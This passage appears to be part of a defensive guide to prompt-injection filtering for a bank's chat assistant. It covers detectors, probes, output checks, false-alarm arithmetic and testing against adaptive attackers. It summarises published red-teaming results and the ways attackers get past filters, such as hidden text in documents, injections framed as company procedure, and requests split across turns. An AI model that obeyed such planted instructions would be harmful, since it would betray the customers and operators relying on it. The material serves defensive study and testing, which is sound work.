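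Harmful-content filters and injection filters are different products. Fomin found that Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built for injections and jailbreaks, caught 37.3% of the indirect injections and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless text.

### Language models as judges and detectors inside the model

An operator can also use a second language model as a judge, asking it whether a text is meant to make the assistant do something the customer didn't request. This needs no training, and the operator can change the question in minutes. But the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin tried four wordings on the same judge. One caught 11% of indirect injections with a 1.4% false positive rate, and another caught 93% with an 18.9% false positive rate. The wording that caught 93% also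 flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. Because the judge reads the hostile text, an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too.

A judge is slow for chat, taking about a second per item according to Kale and Vishwanath (2026) in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Checking a customer's message, two tool results and the reply one after another would add about four seconds to an answer.

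A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate filter model because it reuses numbers that the main model already computes to represent the text. It multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for running a separate small model. An operator who rents a model can't read these internal numbers, but the provider can. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the rented one and probing that.

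Probes can also learn to rely on cues that merely accompany attacks. In the usual test data, attacks arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a detector that ignored the text and used only seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest result. It scored nearly as well as the probes. They then compared each attacked conversation with the same conversation minus the attack. At the default threshold, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of these attack-free versions, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding both kinds of example to the training data cut the figures to 17% and 11%. The same data improved a simple filter based on word counts, so any operator who trains a filter would benefit from including, for each attack, the same conversation without it and harmless text in the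 same format.

### Topic limits and checks on replies

A topic filter checks whether a message falls within the assistant's job. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, lets an operator list topics to deny. The furniture shop could use such a filter to turn away the request for a poem about the sea without recognising it as an injection. But a topic filter misses attacks that stay on topic, such as those in which attackers took over Instagram accounts by making requests that Meta's assistant was meant to handle. It can also be too strict. A bank that bars medical and legal topics may turn away a widow who mentions her husband's illness and will when she asks how to close an account.

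Checks on replies look for the damage itself, so they can work however the attack got in. Some of them need no judgement at all:

- For secrets, the operator can put a random string in its instructions and block any reply that contains it. An exact match almost never blocks an honest reply, but it misses a paraphrased or encoded copy, so real passwords and keys should stay out of the context altogether.
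- For personal data, a general filter can redact anything that looks like a card or account number. A bank's customers need to see their own numbers, so its check should compare each number in the reply with the logged-in customer's records.
- For links, a rule that allows only the operator's own pages helps against theft as well as phishing, because a link can carry stolen data in its address. Kale and Vishwanath cite a 2024 case in which a message in a public Slack channel made Slack's assistant leak private messages through a link. The same rule should cover images, because a browser fetches them without a click.
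- For active code, the application can display the reply as plain text with a little formatting, so that the customer's browser never runs anything the model wrote.

The link rule misses deceptive text, such as a reply asking the customer to type in a password. The invented bank never asks for passwords in chat, so even a crude filter for such requests would catch some of these replies.

Most assistants show words as the model produces them. An operator that filters replies can hold the text until the filter has checked it, which adds delay, or show it at once and risk having to withdraw it after the customer has read it. A bank should hold any reply that contains a link or asks the customer for information.

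Checking the reply with the same filter that checked the prompt adds little. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested filters against jailbreaks of older, weakly protected models. On one of those models, Llama Guard 4 detected 67.6% of the attacks from the prompt alone and 72.0% from the prompt and reply together, while OpenAI's moderation filter went from 39.5% to 39.6%. Chang and colleagues made better use of the output check by adding each attack that only it had caught to the input filter's list of known attacks. The list started empty, and detection rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Those attacks followed known methods, so a bank would probably see slower progress against new ones.

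### Where to put the filters

| Position | Whose text passes through | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer, or a stranger whose text the customer pasted | Length, phrase list, classifier, topic |
| Uploaded or retrieved document | Anyone who can write to the source | Hidden text, classifier trained on documents |
| Tool call | The model, possibly under an attacker's influence | Permissions in ordinary code, match with the customer's request |
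| Tool result | Payers, sellers, other customers | Removal of unneeded fields, classifier trained on tool results |
| Reply | The model, possibly under an attacker's influence | Secrets, other people's data, links, code, requests for passwords |

Many operators start with a filter on the chat box, which can't catch indirect injection because the attack doesn't pass through the chat box. AWS gives the example of a document uploaded to a company's files that contains instructions in white text on a white background. Weeks later, an employee asks the company's chatbot about salaries, and the chatbot retrieves the document. The filter should let the employee's question through because it is harmless, so the operator has to check the document itself, either once at upload or each time the application retrieves it. Checking at upload costs less, but payment notes and other live data need a check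 at retrieval.

Filters on tool calls back up the permission checks. They can catch a call that the customer is allowed to make but didn't ask for, such as a payment in a conversation about opening hours. Detecting such calls usually takes a language model, which adds to running costs. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra models in external deployment and notes that this uses significant compute.

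A filter also needs to read the earlier conversation, because the latest message can be ambiguous on its own. "Yes, do that for all of them" could refer to muting notifications or to sending money. Attackers exploit filters that see only part of an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past Anthropic's older pair of filters, one reading only the prompt and the other only the reply. Attackers scattered fragments of a request for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question.

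Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads the reply together with the conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. That comparison rests on only two successes against the new system, and the attacks sought information about weapons rather than control of an assistant, but the reason for reading the reply and conversation together also applies to an injection spread over several turns. The new filter needed 50% more computing power. Such a filter should get the conversation from the operator's own record, since a customer could forge a copy.

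### Why most alarms are false

At the invented bank the 100 hostile conversations a day contain 600 messages, which for simplicity all count as hostile. The other 599,400 are harmless. Suppose the bank filters customers' messages with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Every day the filter raises 540 true alarms and about 5,994 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If *h* is the share of messages that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

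*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

Because *h* is only 0.001, even a small *f* greatly reduces the share of alarms that are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would bring that share to only about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would bring it to about 47%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real threats are. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would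 be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. The bank's position is better because hostile messages in this example are 50 times as common as hostile records were in Axelsson's.

More honest customers see a false alarm than these percentages suggest, because each customer sends several messages. If errors are independent, a filter with a 1% false positive rate per message flags 5.9% of innocent six-message conversations (1 − 0.99⁶), which is more than 5,800 customers a day. At a 0.1% rate it flags 0.6%. In practice errors cluster, because a customer whose way of writing triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again, so fewer customers see an alarm but some see several in a row.

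A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a filter that never flagged anything would still classify about 99.9% of the bank's messages correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates how well a filter ranks hostile text above harmless text from how good its decisions are at a threshold an operator could accept. A bank should first set the threshold on a sample of its own harmless messages, then measure how much hostile text the filter catches at that threshold. The sample has to be large because, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless messages would produce only one expected alarm, too few to estimate the rate reliably, while 20,000 would produce about 20.

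### What to do with an alarm

Whether to block a message depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a successful attack does the bank harm *H*, and blocking an honest message does harm *C*. At a 1% false positive rate there are about 11 false alarms for each true one, so blocking is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 11 times *C*. If the model would have resisted 98% of the attacks anyway, *H* must be more than about 550 times *C*. A stolen account may well be that much worse than an interrupted chat, but an attack that only gets the assistant to write a poem is not. The decision therefore depends on which tools the assistant has, and the same alarm can deserve different responses in different conversations.

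Blocking suits checks that are nearly always right, such as a check for someone else's account number in a reply, and conversations in which the assistant could move money. Flagging means recording the alarm and letting the conversation continue. The application can also take a precaution when it flags, such as withdrawing the payment tool until the conversation ends, which a customer asking only about opening hours won't notice.

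When a filter blocks a message, the application should reply with a fixed text, such as a request to rephrase the question, that doesn't reveal what triggered the filter. An honest customer can then continue by sending one more message, but an attacker also gets another try and learns that the last one failed.

Of the possible responses to an alarm, handing over to a person gives the best judgement but has the least capacity. If a member of staff needed three minutes per alarm, the 6,534 alarms at a 1% false positive rate would take about 327 hours a day, or 41 full shifts. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* recommends a person in the loop for high-risk cases, and this workload is a reason to limit handover to those cases.

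The bank can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes detection useless, and it analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise. Suppose the bank acts only on a second alarm in the same conversation. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, that happens in about 146 innocent conversations a day and nearly all of the 100 hostile ones. About 41% of the conversations it acts on are then hostile, compared with under 2% if it acted on the first alarm. The gain would be smaller if false positives cluster in the same conversations, and waiting does not stop an attack that needs only one message.

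The application should handle alarms about tool results differently, because the customer didn't write the text. If the assistant refuses to answer whenever a payment note looks hostile, anyone can disable it for a particular customer by sending them a penny with a well-known attack phrase in the note. The application should drop the flagged note from the context, display it separately and let the model answer from the rest.

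### Two-stage filtering

A two-stage filter runs a low-compute check on all text, then a more compute-intensive check on whatever the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only sends the text to the second.

Suppose the bank's first stage catches 95% of hostile messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. It then sends about 30,500 messages a day to the second stage. If the second stage catches 95% of the hostile messages it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 542 true alarms and 300 false ones a day. Together, the two stages detect 90% of hostile messages and flag 0.05% of harmless ones, and 64% of alarms are real. At one second per message, the second stage uses about 8.5 hours of computing time a day, compared with 167 hours if it checked every message, and 95% of harmless messages get through with no extra wait. Over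 six messages, though, about 26% of innocent customers would be delayed at least once if errors are independent.

The second stage's 1% is the weak point in this calculation. Harmless messages that one filter wrongly flags are more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another, so the bank has to measure the second stage on the messages that reach it. It helps if the two stages work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone.

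The final system runs a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier for judgment. In a month-long trial on live traffic, during which the system didn't block anything, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. It used 3.5% of the computing power of the older pair of filters. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. These results are for jailbreaks seeking weapons information, which few honest users ask about, so a bank can copy the design but shouldn't expect the same rates for prompt injection.

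Google DeepMind uses a variant with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The system allows anything the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags anything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage can be a small part of the whole. Kramár and colleagues had to redesign the probe to respond to the most suspicious passage instead of an average.

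An operator without special hardware can first run checks that need even less computation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline whose early stages run on ordinary processors and pass on only texts that score close to the threshold. Widening the band of scores treated as uncertain sends more texts to the slow stage, and the pipeline misses fewer attacks. For toxic language, where the threshold fitted the band badly, widening it raised the delay from about 59 to 75 milliseconds, a difference no customer would notice.

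If the first stage is badly tuned, it can send so many results to the second check that using two stages saves little or no time. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, at the default threshold, an ordinary probe sent 315,000 of every million tool results to the second check, while the probe trained with harmless twins sent 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking compared with 21.

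### How over-blocking shows up

Complaints will reveal only a minority of false alarms, because customers whose questions are refused often rephrase them, phone the bank or give up. The bank can look for signs of this in its records, such as chats that end straight after a refusal, the same question sent three times in different words, and calls from customers who were in the chat ten minutes earlier. To tell how much of this the filter causes, the bank can first run it for a few weeks without blocking anything and have staff read a random sample of what it would have blocked. Once the filter is active, the bank can let a random share of low-risk alarms through and compare how often those customers and blocked customers abandon the chat.

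A low average false positive rate can hide a group of customers for whom the assistant works poorly. Suppose 2% of the bank's harmless messages are in a language on which the filter has a 5% false positive rate, and the rate for the rest is 0.1%. The overall rate is then only about 0.2%, but the filter flags about 26% of harmless six-message conversations in that language.

There is little direct evidence on how injection filters treat dialects. The closest evidence concerns reward models, which score replies during a language model's training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences in African American Language than in White Mainstream English. Reward models are not security filters, but both learn from collections of text in which some ways of writing are scarce. Many languages have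 almost no filters to test, and *AfriGuard* (2026) describes its guardrail models for African languages as initial steps.

The bank should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each language, and for dialects where it can do so without guessing at customers' backgrounds. If the rate is high for one language, the bank can retrain the filter on harmless messages from customers who write in it. Raising the threshold for that language would be the quickest fix, but attackers could then write in it to get the more lenient filter.

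## Testing filters against attackers who adapt

Most published detection rates don't account for attackers who adapt to the filter, for example by switching to the language in which it is most lenient. Researchers usually test a filter on a fixed list of attacks written by other people who didn't know about it. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the message and try again.

A filter can catch far fewer attacks when attackers adapt to it. A detector by Munirathinam that matches synonyms of known attack phrases caught 19 of 20 attacks in a fixed set. It caught none of the 20 after they were rewritten by an adversary who knew which words it treats as synonyms.

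A longer list of test attacks helps less than one might expect. A filter that blocks 9,999 of 10,000 listed attacks scores 99.99%, but attackers who find the one it misses can keep using it. The listed attacks are also ones that worked against older systems, and developers often train their filters on similar material. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

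### How researchers broke twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences in October 2025. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores also train the model that writes the attacks. A third version uses access to the target model's internals to calculate which wording changes would help. The group also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

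| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically tuned safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
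| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

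On the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and the developers of MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked each one on the test its developers had used. PIGuard's better result may partly reflect its many false alarms on AgentDojo in Liu's tests, since a filter that flags so much will also stop some attacks.

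Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a company procedure or as a step the customer's task required. A filter that flagged such texts would also flag many legitimate instructions, so lowering its threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

The automated attacker had the advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a bank's customer would learn at most whether the message got through. But the people in the contest, who had limited information and feedback, still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. On a selected set of cases, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. The participants' figure counts a case as beaten if at least one person beat it, so we can infer little from it about how well a single attacker would do.

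Zhan and colleagues (2025), whose work Munirathinam summarises, had already reached a similar result for indirect injection. They bypassed eight published defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed because they were trained against fixed or weak attacks. In image recognition, adversarial training made models robust only when developers generated new attacks against the model during training, and only to the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI later generated attacks in this way when it trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions, which may be why the model held up fairly well against paid testers.

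### The output check that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations over more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions containing three secrets, including a login token and a database code. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. Each round, it reworked its best attacks, looked for patterns in the replies, and tried little-used strategies from a library of more than 40.

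A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret revealed, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions. The table gives the number of attacks it took to reach 0.9, which normally means that all three secrets leaked.

| Defence | Attacks needed to reach a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter: phrase list and a language model as judge | 390 |
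| Written rules against revealing secrets | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 840 |
| Stated priority of the instructions over the user | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 2,770 |
| All defences except the output check | Not reached in 5,000 |
| Output check alone | No leak of any size in 15,000 |
| All defences | No leak of any size in 15,000 |

The ninth configuration had no defence and leaked everything almost immediately. Deep and colleagues give a combined total of 15,000 for the last two rows, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe add up to 30,000.

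The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the operator's instructions. An attacker's message can't change how that code works, whereas the written rules, delimiters and stated priorities work only if the model follows them. The input filter doesn't depend on the main model either, but it has to anticipate every way an attacker might ask, while the output check only has to look for three secrets.

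The score of zero leaks is still weaker evidence than the number of attacks implies, because the check and the scoring program look for almost the same thing. The check would block a reply containing the exact text of a secret, but a reply that encoded the secret or spelled it out letter by letter could pass, and the scoring program would have recorded it as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It probably also weakened the attacker, which learned from the scores and could not tell which attacks came closest if every reply scored zero. A person reading the replies would notice a secret in a simple code and build on the attack that produced it.

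The results also support layering imperfect defences more strongly than the paper suggests. With everything except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. Leaking a single secret word for word scores 0.30, so no secret leaked that way. This was one run, and the tests covered only single messages, but the best individual defence in the table had collapsed after 2,770 attacks.

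How widely the result applies depends on what an operator can list in advance. The invented bank can list its secrets, its own links and each customer's records, so exact checks can cover these, but it can't list every misleading sentence. If the assistant makes up a fee and urges a customer to cancel a savings account, exact checks miss it because the reply contains no secret or forbidden link. For harms of that kind, as in the Bunq case, the bank has to rely on filters that judge meaning, which attackers can learn to beat.

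### What the models of late 2026 withstand

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones resist attacks much better, but published rates still mean little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker was assumed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports two very different tests.

The first uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks come from public competitions like those Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and Gray Swan chose ones that worked on several models. Nobody adapts them to the model under test. This simulates an attacker who collects known methods and tries them one after another.

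The second test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it unchanged against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade has therefore been trained thoroughly on the task, but not against the models being tested.

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Success after many attempts |
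|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, known attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Opus 5, known attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Fable 5.1, Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Fable 5.1 with injection probes, Shade | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Opus 5, Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Opus 5 with injection probes, Shade | 0.39% | 11 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Sonnet 5, Shade | 0.3% | 7 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
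| Sonnet 5 with injection probes, Shade | 0.09% | 5 of 40 scenarios within 200 |

Fable 5.1 does best on the first test and worst on the second because of a filter. Anthropic sends requests that appear to seek help with cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. In the Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse but made the product easier to attack in another way, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown.

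Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk being detected if they try repeatedly. Attackers are less likely to know a company's private coding agent than a bank's assistant, which any customer can open and study. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports high success rates for it and will use it as its main coding test from now on.

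The average success rate per attempt doesn't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. If Opus 5's 2.68% applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts would break nearly all of them, but the attacks failed in 13 of the 40. A low average can also understate the risk for some operators. Sonnet 5's 0.3% comes to about 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, all in seven scenarios, so an operator whose assistant resembled one of those seven would face a higher success rate than the average.

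Benchmark results also become outdated. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% when the model was released, but it is 4.8% on the updated Gray Swan benchmark, to which Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Some test settings also changed, but newer attacks probably account for much of the rise.

Progress has still been fast. In late 2025, according to The Decoder, a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 found attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Fable 5.1's rate after ten attempts is 0.7%, though on a different set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

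An assistant's working environment matters as much as its model. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 also shows this pattern. After 15 known attacks, the success rate is 4.1% when it operates a screen and 0.0% when it uses tools. A bank's assistant mostly uses tools, so it is in the safer group.

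Operators often choose smaller models because these can serve more customers for the same money. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October, largely matched the company's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. However, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, again mainly when operating a screen (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

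Comparing providers is harder. Anthropic says that the best rival model on the Gray Swan benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, let through 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others between 24% and 53%. These differences are large, but a competitor reported them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the user types the attack and higher ones when it arrives through tools. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found that they did not use the same tests. OpenAI relied on an internal evaluation, and Meta published no such document for a closed model. An operator can use these figures to draw up a shortlist but must then test its own assistant.

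### A test an operator can run

The bank should run the following test on a copy of its assistant, with invented customers and money.

1. Define each harmful outcome so that ordinary code can recognise it. An attack succeeds if a reply to one test customer contains another's balance, if money goes to a payee the customer didn't name, or if a reply asks for a password. The code should look for more than the filter does, including encoded and paraphrased secrets, and staff should read a sample of the replies that it passes as safe. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand, and they warn that language models used as judges can themselves be fooled.

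2. Attack the whole system. The copy needs the same model, instructions, tools, filters and permission checks as the real assistant, and the same fallback model if the provider uses one. The bank can run the test once more with single controls switched off, to find out which of them is doing the work.

3. Include every indirect route. For each source of text on the bank's list of who can write into the context, the tester plants attacks there while a scripted customer asks an ordinary question. For payment notes, the test can follow Blue41's demonstration at Bunq.

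4. Let the attacker learn. A fixed list of known attacks is a cheap first stage, since a system that fails on it needs no further testing. An automated attacker comes next, and then skilled people who have a description of the defences. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, and two of their defences lasted more than 240. A run of 500 rounds with ten attacks each takes 5,000 messages, less than 1% of what the bank's assistant handles in a day.

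5. Measure normal service on the same version. A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero. The bank should put a large sample of harmless conversations through the system and report how many it interrupted and how many customers got what they asked for. Anthropic reports both sides for harmful requests to Haiku 5.5, which responded harmlessly to 99.71% of them and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5.

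6. Repeat the test after each change of model, instructions, tools or filters. The bank should keep every attack that ever worked and run them all again, but also write new ones, because developers will have fixed the system against the old ones. If the provider can update the model without notice, the bank needs a short version of the test that runs on a schedule.

### How much a clean result proves

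Suppose the bank sends its assistant 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attack had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. In general, after *n* independent attacks without a success, the highest rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

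which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The invented bank receives 600 hostile messages a day, so a 1% success rate would mean six successful attacks a day. That is an upper limit, and the real number could well be zero, but the test can't distinguish the two. Lowering the limit to one success a day would take about 1,800 test attacks without a success, and lowering it to one a year would take about 656,000. If a single success would be a disaster, no practical test can show that the assistant is safe enough, and the bank has to remove the assistant's power to do the damage.

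One successful attack in 300 raises the upper limit on the true success rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%. A supplier that reports no successful attacks and another that reports one may therefore have equally good products.

The limit holds only if the attacks are independent, and 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to one attack than to 300. If the bank's list had 30 ideas with ten rewordings each, and all ten rewordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the test would count as 30 attacks. The limit would then be 9.5%, or 57 successes a day.

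Attempts by an attacker who learns aren't independent either, because each one builds on the last, so the bank should count campaigns instead of messages. If 20 testers each spent a day on the assistant and all failed, up to 14% of similar testers might still succeed in a day. In Munirathinam's tests, attacks tailored to a detector of sudden changes in writing style cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but a combination of several detectors caught all 20 attacks. By the same arithmetic, the combination could still miss up to 14% of such attacks, and these were aimed at only one of its detectors.

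However large the sample, the formula describes only attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and attackers don't draw theirs from the bank's list. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the first 250 attacks against security rules at both ends of the instructions extracted no secret, and the worst reply repeated a single phrase. The rule of three would put the limit at 1.2%. The attacker continued to explore, and by round 277 the score had jumped to 0.95. In all the defences that broke, the scores stayed close to zero for a long time and then rose abruptly in one round.

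Once an attacker finds a message that works, the earlier rate no longer describes the risk. The attacker can send the message again, to the same assistant or through a payment note to thousands of customers, and it may work nearly every time. The bank can therefore use its test to reject a bad system and to get some idea of how much effort it takes to break a better one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that in a good evaluation, testers try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

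### Whether a beatable filter is worth having

Defenders reply that a filter can be useful even if attackers can beat it, because it can make attacks take more effort and failed attempts trigger alarms. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing detectors as easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Their results don't contradict the claim about effort, because they deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and state that they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break.

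There is some evidence that the number of attacks needed varies a great deal between models. Without any added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 revealed everything to Deep and colleagues' attacker within 100 attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 to reach its worst leak. Each model was attacking a copy of itself, so part of the difference may come from the attackers, but needing 30 times as many attacks would put off many people who are only curious.

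The invented bank can estimate what a filter adds. Suppose one in 50 hostile messages would steer the assistant without a filter, and the bank installs a filter that catches 90% of hostile messages regardless of whether they would have worked. An attacker then needs an average of 500 attempts instead of 50, and about 450 of them trigger alarms. That many alarms from a single account would be hard to miss, even among the roughly 6,000 false alarms the bank gets each day at a 1% false positive rate.

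The estimate assumes that the attacker practises on the bank's own assistant. But many filters are free to download and anyone can rent the same model, so a careful attacker can practise elsewhere and send the bank only the finished message, which may trigger no alarm. The attacker's copy of the assistant doesn't need to be exact. Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks because they transferred from one model to another, and Shade had trained only on older models when it broke 27 scenarios against Opus 5.

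The bank can make attackers' rehearsals less reliable by keeping its thresholds, exact instructions and history of past alarms private. Munirathinam expects detectors that depend on such private information to resist attackers better than those that depend only on published code. But in the one comparison Nasr and colleagues offer, secrecy helped little. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know the method and 95% when they did.

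The reply is right about most attackers, who are impatient and copy what they find online, but not about the few who prepare, and those few matter most where there is money to steal. The bank should keep the filter but decide what the assistant may do as if the filter weren't there. The alarms will also be much less useful if the bank looks at each conversation separately, because an attacker can spread 450 of them over a hundred short chats.

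## Limiting the length of a conversation and protecting its record

Limiting the length of a chat is useful, but it does little to stop an attacker who can open many chats. People use "session limit" to mean at least six different controls, each for a different problem.

| Limit | What it caps | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | Messages before the application clears the history | Attacks that build up gradually; instructions that lose their hold |
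| Tokens per message and per session | Text the model has to read | Hostile text buried in long material; filters that weaken with length; large bills |
| Idle timeout | Time since the last message | Someone else picking up an unlocked phone |
| Absolute timeout | Time since the session began, however busy it is | Stolen logins; planted text that stays in the context |
| Sessions per account | Conversations open at once or started in a day | Starting again after every refusal |
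| Daily quota | Messages or tokens per account across all sessions | Automated searches for an attack that works; use of the assistant as a free general-purpose model |

None of them does much about a planted payment note, which can work as soon as its victim asks one ordinary question.

### How models behave in long conversations

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns in which the user set rules for the replies, such as a maximum length. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules set at the start, and by 63% when the user added rules one at a time. The accuracy of the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% with a single rule.

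Those rules came from users and concerned style, so they are only a rough guide to how long an operator's security rules hold. But other work also suggests that models follow instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. In *StateWise* (2026), a small open model obeyed 89% of the rules in force at its first reply and 65% of those in force at its eighth. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models gradually drift from an assigned role, and drift further when the user is pursuing a goal, as a bank's customers usually are. The dialogues were well within the models' maximum context, so the instructions were still available to them.

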